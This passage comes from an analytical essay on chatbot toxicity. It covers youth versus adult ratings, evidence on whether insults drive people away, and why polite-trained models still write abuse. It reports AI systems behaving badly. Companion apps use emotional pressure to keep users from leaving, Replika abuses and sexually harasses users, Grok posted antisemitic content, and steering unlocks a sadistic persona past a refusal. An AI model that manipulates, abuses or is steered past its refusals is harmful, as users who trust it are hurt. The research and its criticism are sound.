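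Perspective scored low because of how the researchers chose the texts. Adults had called all of them harmless, including those that the young participants flagged. A detector that matched adult judgement perfectly would therefore flag nothing and be right only about the texts that the young participants also found harmless. Those made up roughly 43 percent of the test, an estimate based on another program that called nearly everything toxic and scored 0.566. Perspective's accuracy of 0.440 is thus about what a detector that matched the adults perfectly would achieve. It doesn't show how well Perspective recognizes insults that teenagers and adults would both find toxic.

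GLM-4 scored 0.732, well above the 0.566 for flagging everything, so it did learn something, though it may not have learned only about toxicity. In the study's statistical analysis, all the harmless examples came from the public collections, where the researchers had entered "stranger" as the speaker. If they chose GLM-4's harmless training examples the same way, the model could have learned that any text from a friend or relative is toxic. A test on new participants that included harmless messages from friends would show whether it did.

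### Remarks from family and friends

Li and colleagues conclude that young people tolerate more from people close to them, but see a toxic remark from those people as riskier than one from a stranger. In their example, a comment on how someone plays a game sounds like a joke from a friend but rude from a stranger. They say the risk is higher because young people expect support from family and friends, so contempt from them is also a disappointment.

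The evidence for tolerance is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Participants were less likely to call a remark toxic if it came from a partner, friend or acquaintance, but family made no significant difference. And if the speaker in every harmless example was a stranger, as the researchers describe, we can't tell from the data how often young people excuse a friend. Another study offers some support. Li and colleagues report that *Personally Targeted Risk vs. Humor*, by Park, Gracie and colleagues, found similar tolerance when it compared young people's judgements of private Instagram messages with those of outsiders.

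The finding about risk is more reliable because it compares only remarks that participants had already called toxic. Remarks from family members were more likely than those from strangers to be rated medium or high risk. For remarks from friends or partners, only a medium rating was more likely. But the collection has only 175 remarks from family, and participants probably remembered and submitted the ones that had hurt most.

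None of these texts came from a chatbot, so any lesson for chatbots is an inference. Some teenagers describe companion chatbots as people close to them. In posts examined for *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), one called a character "my free therapist, my friend, my partner", and another took comfort in a character that acted as a father. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers and found that knowing the companion was a program did not prevent guilt, grief or distress.

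If such a user treats the chatbot as they would a friend or parent, they might excuse a contemptuous reply that they would resent from a stranger, but a reply they couldn't excuse might hurt them more. A company that measured harm by counting complaints would then underestimate it. But the comparison may fail, because a parent has years of shared history with a child and real power over the child's life, while a user can delete a chatbot.

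### Have minors rated chatbot replies?

A few recent studies have asked young people to judge chatbots, though not rude ones. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and their parents two short conversations in which a chatbot advises a student whose classmates ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot is warm and personal, with lines such as "I've got your back no matter what happens". In the other, it is kind but reminds the student that AI has no feelings. Among those who expressed a view, 67 percent of the children and 53 percent of the parents preferred the warm version. Fourteen percent of the children preferred the more detached version, half the share among parents.

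So children and adults can disagree about how friendly a chatbot's replies should be. On average, the children who chose the warm version had poorer family relationships and more anxiety than those who chose the detached one. An isolated child might not welcome a cool reply that an adult finds proper, but the study didn't test whether anyone would find it rude or leave the conversation.

The difference between ages was smaller in Norway. In *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* (Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg, 2026), 123 pupils aged 16 to 20 and 31 health professionals rated answers to young people's questions about mental health, without knowing whether GPT-4 or a professional had written them. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. In their written remarks, however, 84 percent of the professionals mentioned a problem, compared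 with 49 percent of the pupils. Some of those problems concerned tone, such as a lack of warmth. The professionals' training may explain this difference better than their age.

Elsewhere, adults still do most of the judging. *YouthSafe* (2025) collected 344 real chatbot conversations from 15 people aged 13 to 21, but three researchers labelled them. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) relied on parents and experts to review young people's conversations with companion chatbots. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of 18 chatbots from November 2026, used simulated teenagers and 22 safety criteria that drew on advice from clinicians. Such criteria suit questions like whether a chatbot should recommend a medicine, because clinicians know more about this than teenagers do. They are less suited to rudeness, because the definition of toxicity depends on how a reader reacts.

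Researchers have good reason to hesitate before showing insults to children. Skjuve and colleagues left out questions about suicidal thoughts, sexual abuse and eating disorders to protect their participants. But the Fudan team asked minors to judge hurtful language, with their parents' consent and social workers available to support them. The same arrangement could work for chatbot replies, provided a group of adults rated the same replies for comparison.

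## Does toxic language make people leave?

The clause about leaving makes Jigsaw's definition a prediction about behaviour. Researchers can test it by taking texts that raters or detectors call toxic and checking what readers did next. The claim to test is that, for the same reader in the same situation,

$$P(\text{leaves}\mid\text{toxic text}) > P(\text{leaves}\mid\text{harmless text}).$$

This claim is weaker than the definition, because "likely" suggests a high chance rather than just an increased one. "Leaves" could also mean closing one conversation, no longer writing but still reading, or giving up a website for good, and the evidence differs for each.

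### Insulted Wikipedia editors

Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023) conducted the largest study of people who were themselves insulted, *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*. They collected 57 million comments from the user talk pages of 8.5 million editors in six languages. Editors use these pages to write to a particular colleague, so an insult there usually has a clear target. They counted a comment as toxic if Perspective API scored it at least 0.8 on any of six attributes.

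The researchers compared how many days each editor was active in the 100 days before the comment and the 100 days after it. Since many editors drift away from Wikipedia anyway, they made the same comparison for similarly active editors who had received a harmless comment, and subtracted one change from the other:

$$\Delta=(A_{\text{toxic}}-B_{\text{toxic}})-(A_{\text{harmless}}-B_{\text{harmless}}),$$

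where $B$ and $A$ are the average numbers of active days before and after. On English Wikipedia, 36,332 editors lost an average of 1.2 active days each. The loss ranged from 0.3 days on the Italian edition to 1.9 on the French, and comments with higher toxicity scores preceded larger losses.

The average loss of one day in a hundred combines editors who carried on as before with others who never came back. Newcomers were the most likely to leave. About 47 percent of people who edit English Wikipedia once never do so again, while the risk of leaving after the hundredth edit is only 0.7 percent. At every stage in between, the risk was higher after a toxic comment. Newcomers who received one after their first or second edit were 1.8 times less likely to continue. If 53 in 100 would normally edit again, only about 29 would do so at that ratio. Toxic comments seem to raise the chance of leaving,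 but established editors would still be unlikely to leave, since even a fivefold increase would bring the risk for someone with 100 edits to just 3.5 percent.

The study can't prove that the insults made editors leave, because it didn't assign insults at random. Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge that a wider quarrel might explain both the insult and the editor's withdrawal. A vandal might also get an angry message and a block on the same day, and the data would make it look as if the insult drove them away.

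Editors' own accounts make it more believable that toxic language causes people to leave. Smirnov and colleagues cite a 2015 survey of 3,845 Wikipedians in which 20 percent of those who had witnessed harassment said they had stopped contributing for a while, and 5 percent said they had stopped altogether. The survey was voluntary, and people who had left for good were presumably less likely to see it, so 5 percent may be too low.

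### Readers who stay for the quarrel

People who only read toxic posts seem to behave differently. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people in 2022 to install a browser extension, without telling them the study was about toxicity. After two weeks, the extension started hiding toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen half of them, and continued for six weeks. It used the Detoxify detector with a threshold of 0.3. This removed about 7 percent of what those participants would have seen and cut the average toxicity score by 73 percent.

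People with cleaner feeds spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (a 9 percent drop) and 0.6 fewer on YouTube (7 percent). If toxic comments drove readers away, these people should have stayed longer. Their time on Twitter didn't change significantly, although they opened it less often. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on a set of other websites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. The result is more surprising because the raters whose labels trained the detector had been asked about leaving a discussion.

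The extension also hid some of the replies, so participants may have been reacting to the loss of conversations rather than the loss of toxicity. To check whether toxicity itself attracts attention, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues showed another 4,120 people posts that varied in toxicity. People shown posts that were more toxic were 6 percentage points more likely to open the comments, even though doing so took time and earned them nothing. The researchers attribute this to curiosity.

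People can be curious about a post without enjoying it. Participants found a hateful post less entertaining than a similar neutral one, and there was some evidence that they wanted more money to read others like it. However, they found a profane post more entertaining than a neutral version. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, show that a website funded by advertising can profit from content that harms its users, as long as the content keeps them there. They warn against treating longer visits as a sign that users are better off.

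The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because an insult can drive away its target while attracting onlookers. But targets don't always withdraw. *Twitter Users' Behavioral Response to Toxic Replies* (2022) sampled 79,800 conversations and followed their authors for nine weeks. Those who had received toxic replies were more likely than others to unfollow their attackers, but also to join in conversations and to reply in a toxic way, so many apparently kept arguing after cutting off the attacker.

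People who stay may also change how they write. In the browser experiment, participants with less toxic feeds wrote posts and comments that were 30 percent less toxic on Facebook and 25 percent less toxic on Twitter. In *From toxicity to conformity*, Alvisi, Popa and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500 million Telegram messages and found that most users matched the level of toxicity in each chat.

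### Do toxic discussions lose people faster?

In *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption in Jigsaw's definition. They analysed about 500 million comments from eight platforms, going back to the Usenet forums of 1989. They divided long discussions into equal segments and measured participation in each segment as the number of different people commenting divided by the number of comments. Ten comments by ten people give a participation of 1, and ten comments by two people give 0.2.

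Participation usually fell as a discussion went on, while the share of toxic comments stayed about the same. A constant level of toxicity could still drive out a few people at every stage, so comparing unusually toxic discussions with others is a better test. Avalle and colleagues found that participation fell at almost the same rate in both. They conclude that toxic language does not invariably discourage people from taking part.

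The design could still miss many departures. The researchers had to choose long discussions to see any trend, so this part of the analysis would leave out an insult that ended a discussion after three comments. Participation also stays the same if an insulted person leaves and an onlooker joins. The study is good evidence that toxic discussions can continue, but it provides little evidence of whether the person insulted stays in them.

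*User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (2022) found that conversations containing toxic tweets are longer, but this could happen even if toxicity had no effect on anyone. If one tweet in twenty is toxic at random, a conversation of 10 tweets has a 40 percent chance of containing a toxic one, and a conversation of 50 has a 92 percent chance.

### What people do when a machine is rude

A chatbot's user is usually the only reader and the only other participant in the conversation. A user the chatbot insults is therefore more like the Wikipedia editors than like people scrolling through Facebook. If the chatbot insults somebody else, the user is more like an onlooker and may well stay to read more.

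Experiments with rude machines have mostly measured how people feel or perform, not whether they leave. In *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions*, Roth, Reig and colleagues (2019) had 40 people play 35 rounds of a strategy game against Pepper, a humanoid robot that made either encouraging or discouraging remarks regardless of how well they played. All 40 finished every round, but those who heard discouraging remarks rated the robot more negatively and chose the best moves less consistently.

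The effect on their play was small. The researchers measured rationality on a scale where 0 means choosing at random, and the discouraged players scored 0.51 against 0.58 for the others. But in the smaller group who also played a second session, discouraged players had scored higher in the first session, with 0.39 against 0.23 for encouraged players. The fact that everyone stayed is weak evidence that discouragement doesn't make people leave, because volunteers in a laboratory expect to finish the task.

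Some people complain instead of leaving. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) tested a chatbot that challenged people's choices, such as a decision not to vote. Some participants called it "snarky", "crass" or "rude", and one was startled by its aggression. Others found it playful or compared it to a comedy routine, so a reply that offends one user may amuse another.

Retaliation is also possible, although people may disapprove of it. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), 20 of 24 participants were generally against being rude to a rude robot, often because of how it might affect the person's own character or bystanders. Twelve still thought it was somewhat understandable.

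### Companion chatbots that won't say goodbye

The most informative experiments on staying and leaving are about manipulation, which overlaps with toxicity but often involves no insult. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 1,200 goodbyes to six companion apps. Five responded with emotional pressure, in 37 percent of cases on average. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

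The researchers then had 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot replied to the goodbye in one of six ways, and participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Chatbot's answer to "goodbye" | Average seconds before leaving | Average further messages | Intention to quit the app |
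|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving without answering | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm and saying "you're not going" | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |

Of the replies, the grab best fits the definition of toxicity because it openly denies the user's right to leave. It kept people in the conversation about four times as long as a neutral farewell but produced the strongest intention to quit the app, so its effect on leaving depends on whether one considers the current conversation or longer-term use of the app.

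People stayed longer, but statistical analysis linked their extra messages to anger, and in the case of the hint to curiosity, not to enjoyment. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative answer. In 75 percent of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite. One person whose arm the chatbot had "grabbed" offered to come back after eight that evening, while another asked, "Are you threatening me?"

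These participants were paid adults who had used the chatbot for 15 minutes, and saying they intended to quit an imaginary app had no consequences for them. Someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for a year might react differently.

Evidence from long-term users is weaker because it consists mostly of what they chose to post. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) examined 35,390 excerpts from conversations with the companion chatbot Replika and found 10,314 instances of harmful behaviour, 658 of them verbal abuse. When one user asked what Replika had learned about them, it answered "You're a failure", and the user swore back. The study did not track what happened to users afterwards, and anyone who quit immediately may never have posted the conversation.

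App store reviews are more likely to include people who left. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examines 800 reviews containing complaints about Replika's sexual behaviour. A sexual message isn't necessarily toxic, but continuing after a user has said no is plainly disrespectful, and 177 of the reviews included this complaint. Some users told the chatbot to stop, downvoted its replies or appealed to the developers. One user who had wanted a friend wrote that it was "time to uninstall".

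The researchers argue that many people put up with this behaviour because they depended on Replika for emotional support, but their main example doesn't show this. In it, a reviewer who had planned to use Replika because of anxiety wrote that it had traumatized them and that they hated it, which sounds more like someone giving up than staying. Dependence could well keep people in a harmful conversation, but reviews can't show how often it does.

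### Staying in spite of an insult, leaving without one

The definition's clause about leaving works worst for people who cannot leave. Suppose a school requires a pupil to complete twenty exercises with a tutoring chatbot, which answers a mistake with "Even the slow group got this one." The pupil finishes the exercises because they count towards a grade. Taken literally, the definition says the reply is not toxic, since it had almost no chance of ending the conversation. By the same definition, removing the exit button would make the tutor less toxic even if its replies stayed the same.

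People also leave conversations that contain no rudeness. According to Inside Retail, a Brunel Business School study found that chatbots that repeat answers or ask too many questions can make customers abandon a purchase or even a brand. Customers can also get angry at a polite chatbot. Researchers at QUT, an Australian university, found that after a chatbot had failed to help, customers were more likely to become aggressive if they learned only late in the conversation that a human employee was available.

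A related experiment suggests that correct answers can matter more than courtesy. Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, asked 59 young adults with engineering backgrounds to work with a strict robot that made no mistakes and a polite one that did. Participants rated the strict robot higher. But it wasn't insulting, and participants weren't deciding whether to leave, so the result shows only that politeness didn't make up for mistakes.

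Leaving is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a reply to be toxic in the ordinary sense. Jigsaw's published definition doesn't treat leaving as sufficient, so a customer bored by a polite chatbot is a problem only for the looser rating forms. But the definition does require that a toxic reply be likely to make someone leave, and the example of the pupil shows why that requirement is a mistake.

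### Is the clause only a yardstick?

A defender of the definition could reply that the clause is meant to give raters a common standard, not to predict whether people will leave. Without a common standard, people interpret "toxic" in their own ways, as they did in the American rating study of 2021. Raters can more easily imagine whether a comment would make them leave, and they can distinguish a "somewhat likely" departure from a "very likely" one.

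This is a good defence of the clause as an instruction for labelling comments. Raters' answers can rank comments usefully even if few readers leave, and the Wikipedia results fit this, since higher scores went with larger losses of activity. But the defence assumes that the clause makes raters more consistent. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of raters the same comments, including the clause in only one group's instructions, and comparing how often raters agreed within each group.

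Even as a standard for rating comments, the clause is biased. It asks raters to imagine an ordinary discussion, so it measures insults by how people react when they can easily leave. For chatbots, it would be better to ask whether a reply would make someone *want* to leave if they could do so freely and still get help elsewhere. That would cover the pupil with the compulsory tutor and the people who kept saying goodbye to a chatbot that kept the conversation going. It would still miss a user who believes they deserve contempt and doesn't want to escape it, so in that case raters would have to judge the disrespect itself.

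The defence also fails when a company uses actual departures to judge whether its chatbot is toxic. In the goodbye experiment, a company that measured only conversation length would have preferred the chatbot that described grabbing people by the arm to the one that wished them a peaceful day.

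## Why do models trained to be polite still produce toxic replies?

Alignment training makes a chatbot polite most of the time, but the chatbot's underlying model learned to write abuse before that training began. Whether it writes abuse in a reply depends largely on the conversation so far and on any character or tone a developer or user has given it.

### Abuse in the training text

Language models learn from text that includes people's quarrels. Gehman and colleagues found that about 4 percent of the documents in a sample of GPT-2's training text scored as toxic.

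Insults are probably easy for language models to learn because people rarely invent new ones. A model that predicts the next token handles such often-repeated patterns well. Tantucci and Culpeper (2026), in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, cite two earlier studies. In face-to-face disputes linked to religious hate crime, 89.3 percent of impolite remarks used stock wording, such as "you" followed by an insulting noun. Among YouTube comments about Barack Obama's election, the figure was 93.5 percent.

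If developers filtered every insult out of the training data, the model would struggle to recognize insults, translate them or help a user who had received one.

### Continuing in the same style

A model generates each token based on the text before it, so it tends to continue in the same style. In the training text, a courteous letter usually gets a courteous answer, and an insult often gets another insult. Tantucci and Culpeper call this the Principle of (Im)politeness Reciprocity, which holds that people feel pressure to match how polite or rude others are to them. A model trained on text by people who retaliate can reproduce this pattern without taking offense.

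### What alignment training changes

A common form of alignment training rewards replies that raters prefer, while penalizing the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Let $p_0(y\mid c)$ be the probability of reply $y$ in context $c$ before this training, $r(c,y)$ the reward, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. If the training worked perfectly, the new probability would be

$$p(y\mid c)\propto p_0(y\mid c)\,e^{r(c,y)/\beta}.$$

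A reply with a low reward becomes rarer, but its probability never quite reaches zero if the model could write it before.

As a hypothetical example, suppose training cuts the odds of a toxic reply a thousandfold in every context. Where the original model was toxic once in 1,000 replies, the trained model would be toxic about once in a million. In a quarrel where the original was toxic half the time, the trained model would be toxic about once in 1,000 replies. In a scene where the original was abusive 99 times in 100, about 9 percent of the trained model's replies would still be toxic. Real training is less even, and the reduction is likely to be smaller in situations that the training examples rarely covered.

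Researchers have shown that training a model to be polite doesn't remove its ability to write toxic replies. They did this by "steering" models, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal state while it writes. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma-3-27B refused to play a sadistic character. With slight steering, it answered the same request in that character's voice and expressed pleasure in other people's suffering. In an example from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), steering had the opposite effect. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, playing a resentful person, described at length how it would mock strangers online. When the researchers steered it towards its default assistant character, it gave a detached account of why some people post nasty comments. Both papers print selected examples, so they don't show how often models would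 produce such abuse without steering.

Soon after ChatGPT's release, some people suspected that its politeness was superficial. Microsoft had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, in March 2016, a day after releasing it, because of toxic behaviour. An early column in Communications of the ACM argued that ChatGPT, by comparison, gave only an illusion that the problem was coming under control.

### ChatGPT in arguments about parking

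Tantucci and Culpeper tested how rude an alignment-trained model would become in a hostile context. They took five real arguments over parking spaces from YouTube videos that the uploaders had labelled "rude" or "nasty". At each turn, they gave ChatGPT the argument so far and asked for one speaker's most plausible reply to another. Before the next turn, they replaced ChatGPT's reply with what the person had really said.

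The researchers call the model ChatGPT 4.0, but OpenAI told Euronews that it was GPT-4o, which is no longer available (Desmarais, 2026, *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*).

Each reply scored two points for every stock insult or threat, one for every impolite word and one for aiming the attack at "you", plus an adjustment for length. Before that adjustment, "idiot" would score 3, because it counts as both an insult and an impolite word, and "you fucking idiot" would score 5.

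ChatGPT's replies averaged 1.04 points, about half a point less than people's replies. The 95 percent credible interval for the difference is 0.08 to 0.97, so ChatGPT was probably milder, but perhaps only slightly. It used impolite words about a third as often as people did.

Its replies also grew more hostile as the arguments went on, by an estimated 0.08 points per turn. Over 15 turns this adds 1.2 points, slightly more than one extra swear word would add. The interval for this estimate runs from 0.01 to 0.14 per turn, so the true increase over 15 turns could be anywhere from almost nothing to about two points. Some replies were plainly abusive. One called a man a "speccy little gobshite", and another threatened to scratch his car with a key.

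ChatGPT was occasionally ruder than the person whose part it played. In one dispute, a driver who joined the argument said "Excuse me" and politely asked whether someone could move, but ChatGPT's version of her told a man to "get a grip".

One weakness of the scores is that longer replies score higher even when the words are polite. By the scaling in the researchers' worked example, a courteous reply of 24 words would score about 2.6, while "Idiot!" would score about 1.7. Tantucci and Culpeper say that ChatGPT's turns got longer as well as ruder, so length alone may explain part of the increase in their scores.

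The formula also gives no points for sarcasm or other implied insults, which appeared in 27 percent of ChatGPT's turns and 9 percent of the human turns. When one man threatened violence, his real opponent swore at him, but ChatGPT, writing the opponent's reply, wrote "real tough guy, aren't you?" Culpeper's earlier work suggests that people can find an unconventional insult more offensive than a stock one, so ChatGPT may have been harsher than its scores suggest.

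### Does this show that ChatGPT retaliates?

The researchers asked ChatGPT to write what an angry person would say, which is closer to writing dialogue for a play than to answering a user. ChatGPT sometimes asked them to confirm that the material was for an academic project. None of its insults was aimed at the person typing, who had asked for a realistic reply. According to Digital Today, Dan McIntyre, a professor who has done related research, similarly cautioned that the specific conditions of the experiment may have produced the results, which limits how far they generalize.

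Tantucci and Culpeper themselves cite a 2025 study by Quan and Chen in which people were impolite to ChatGPT directly. Its replies were less engaged than usual, but not clearly rude.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of a long quarrel from the effect of the latest insult, because the people grew angrier as the quarrel went on. Researchers could separate the two by giving a model the same late insult with and without the earlier argument and comparing the replies.

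Reading an argument doesn't change a model's parameters, the numbers it acquired in training, although Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* announces the findings with the phrase "can learn to seek revenge". The hostile text affects replies only while it remains in the context, so a new conversation normally starts without it.

Tantucci and Culpeper argue that developers face a dilemma with no clear solution, because they want a model to be moral but build it to imitate people, who often aren't. The conflict is real, but the study's results show that developers can limit how much rudeness a model copies. ChatGPT swore much less than the people it was imitating, even when the task invited swearing.

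### Eight newer models under repeated abuse

In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test, in which the user attacks the chatbot itself. They tested eight model configurations in July 2026, in English and Chinese, without a system prompt. In the main test, a user asks for help with something harmless, such as code or a plan, and then becomes frustrated, insulting, personally abusive and finally relentlessly abusive. Each configuration went through 48 of these five-turn conversations. Another 64 conversations, in which the user was frustrated but never insulting, brought the total to 448.

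Three other language models labelled every reply by majority vote. The table shows how many of each configuration's 48 final replies had each feature. A reply could have several features.

| Model | Left unconditionally | Offered further help | Did some work on a task | Objected to the user's tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 21 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3 Max | 13 | 24 | 16 | 18 |
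| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 48 | 8 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 40 | 38 | 36 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 48 | 44 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 48 | 7 | 47 |

"Left unconditionally" means the reply ended the task or conversation without mentioning any way to resume it. No replies did this in the first three turns, four did in the fourth turn, and 62 did in the fifth. The rates were about the same in English and Chinese.

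This study measured withdrawal, and its labels don't cover whether a reply mocked or belittled the user. They also leave out humour and moral condemnation. A model that finished the code but mocked the user would get much the same labels as one that finished it politely. The results therefore neither confirm nor refute the claim that models answer abuse with abuse. Guey and colleagues have published the replies, so other researchers could label them for toxicity.

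In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots talked to people who had posted toxic comments online. In 21 percent of the conversations, the participant swore at the chatbot, dismissed it or otherwise tried to provoke it. The chatbots typically stayed calm and kept encouraging the person to reflect.

### Is a cold exit unreasonable?

Gemini typically left abusive conversations with a message like "Understood. I will leave the conversation here." This is neither disrespectful nor unreasonable, because several rounds of abuse are a good reason to leave. Many people would say the same to a stranger who kept insulting them.

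A reply could still seem rude if it doesn't say how to get help later, since customers expect that from a service. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 always included this information, but they seldom did any more of the work in the same reply. A friendly invitation to come back later may not help someone who urgently needs the code much more than a cold goodbye would.

The same exit would be unreasonable if the user were only frustrated. This happened in one of the 64 comparison conversations, too few to estimate a rate for any single model. An exit could also be unreasonable when the abuse is a sign of distress, for example if a user mentions suicide between two insults. The researchers used only harmless tasks, so they didn't test whether a model would notice that distress.

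A model's announcement that it is ending the conversation may not be true. Guey and colleagues measured the content of the replies, not whether an application closed the conversation. In four conversations, a model announced an unconditional exit in the fourth turn, but in three of them its reply to the fifth message was no longer an unconditional exit. An application can close the conversation, however. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that Claude may end extreme conversations on Anthropic's own services.

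### How often users are hostile

How much hostile contexts matter depends partly on how often users are hostile. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched 777,453 English conversations from 2023 with 25 models, using a list of hostile phrases and OpenAI's moderation labels. At least one of the two methods flagged about 5 percent of users' messages, but many of these asked for toxic content or contained hostile words that weren't aimed at the model. After correcting for these errors, they estimated that users mistreated the assistant in 0.90 percent of messages. This figure includes insults and attempts to pressure a model into breaking its rules.

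Most of the conversations came from a website where people compare models and often try to break them, so the rate may differ in everyday use. If each message independently had a 0.90 percent chance of being hostile, someone who sent 100 messages would have about a 60 percent chance of sending at least one hostile message. The real figure would be lower because hostile messages cluster in the same conversations.

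The analytics company Searchable studied messages that Americans sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026, and found that about a third of users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot (葉, 2026, *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*). The sample contained 8 million messages, with 19.1 offensive expressions per 10,000 words, according to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*. In a separate survey reported in TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*, nearly 70 percent of users admitted to swearing at chatbots out of frustration.

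Much of this anger is a reaction to the model's replies. In Searchable's data, 52 percent of hostile messages followed an ignored instruction, a wrong or invented answer, or a misunderstanding. Another 8 percent followed a refusal or a lecture.

Hostility also tends to increase as a conversation goes on. In conversations with at least twelve user messages, Zeng and colleagues' phrase list flagged insults, threats and similar language in 0.53 percent of second messages and 1.25 percent of twelfth messages. The list often flagged harmless text, so the rise is more informative than the percentages themselves.

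Apologies from the model didn't seem to help. The list flagged 3.16 percent of user messages that followed an apology, compared with 1.66 percent of users' other replies. Hard tasks may produce both apologies and anger, but the link between them remained when the researchers accounted for refusals, conversation length and earlier hostility. In a small sample of genuine apologies, more than half did nothing to fix the problem. Users have some reason to be annoyed when the model apologizes and then repeats the same wrong answer.

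Dealing with angry users is therefore a normal part of a chatbot's work, and developers need to test how models respond to them. Anthropic has also tried to limit the abuse itself. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new rules on abusive behaviour towards its models, which took effect on 12 November. The rules ban "sustained and needless" abuse (Shanklin, *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, 2026), but EconoTimes notes that they don't cover ordinary frustration.

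### Assigned characters and tones

A model can become abusive even when the user isn't angry. Asking it to play a character also changes which replies are likely, because a bully in a story rarely talks like a helpful assistant.

*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) was among the first studies to measure this on a large scale. The researchers used the system prompt to assign ChatGPT 90 different characters, including historical figures, and scored more than half a million of its texts with Perspective API. Toxicity rose up to sixfold depending on the character, and the characters included people who weren't villains, such as the boxer Muhammad Ali, one of the paper's main examples. Whichever character it was playing, the model also wrote about some groups, such as certain races, with up to three times as much toxicity as others. The researchers asked it for opinions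 about people and groups, so the results mostly concern contempt for third parties rather than for the user. The version of ChatGPT they tested is long out of date, so its scores are weak evidence about current models.

*Persistent Personas?* (2025) suggests that the effect of an assigned character can fade. Models with assigned characters were at first more likely than others to comply with harmful requests, but as the conversation went on, they refused more of these requests and behaved more like models without a character. Hostility grew in the parking disputes because every new turn renewed it, whereas a character described once at the start may lose influence as other text piles up. The two studies also measured different things, since a model can comply with a harmful request without being rude.

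A simple instruction about tone can be enough to make a polite model rude. When Gizmodo asked ChatGPT to be mean, it wrote a list of comebacks to people who insult AI, including jibes about their spelling and their taste in podcasts. Someone who asks for these will probably laugh, but a developer can put a similar instruction in a system prompt that users never see.

### Grok in July 2025

In July 2025, the chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. A few days later, xAI publicly blamed a change to the instructions the chatbot received on X, and said the underlying language model was not at fault. The instructions, which had been active for about 16 hours, told Grok to be blunt even if this offended people, match the tone of the post it was answering and reply like a human.

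According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to prioritize being engaging over its other values and to echo hateful views that users had already expressed in the same thread. If so, the instructions strengthened the model's existing tendency to match the style of the conversation, in public threads where some users were trying to provoke it.

xAI's explanation is plausible, but it came from the company responsible for Grok. xAI said it had identified the harmful instructions through experiments, but it didn't publish enough detail for others to repeat those experiments. The explanation also leaves unclear why Grok's alignment training failed so easily, since an instruction to match a post's tone needn't lead a chatbot to praise Hitler. xAI removed the instructions, but that alone would not have removed the model's ability to write such posts.

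## When does toxicity appear in tasks that did not call for it?

The angry speakers in the parking disputes and xAI's instructions to Grok both made rude text more likely, but models sometimes write toxic text without such influences. Unintended toxic output is toxic text that a model writes without being instructed to, such as when translating or helping with homework.

Suppose a school nurse uses a translation program to tell a boy's parents, in Catalan, that he is healthy but gangly, and the program translates "gangly" as a word for "bastard". The nurse doesn't expect an insult and can't read Catalan, so the nurse sends the message unchecked. The parents assume the translation is accurate and blame the nurse. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot for a roast has agreed to the insults and can read them before showing them to anyone.

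Unintended toxic output is worse for the person who relied on the model, though requested toxicity can still do more harm overall, for instance when a pupil asks for a hundred insults to send to a classmate. Unintended toxicity also doesn't fit Jigsaw's definition well. An insult the nurse can't read won't make the nurse leave the discussion, and though it might well drive the parents away, they were never using the program.

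### Insults that translation programs add

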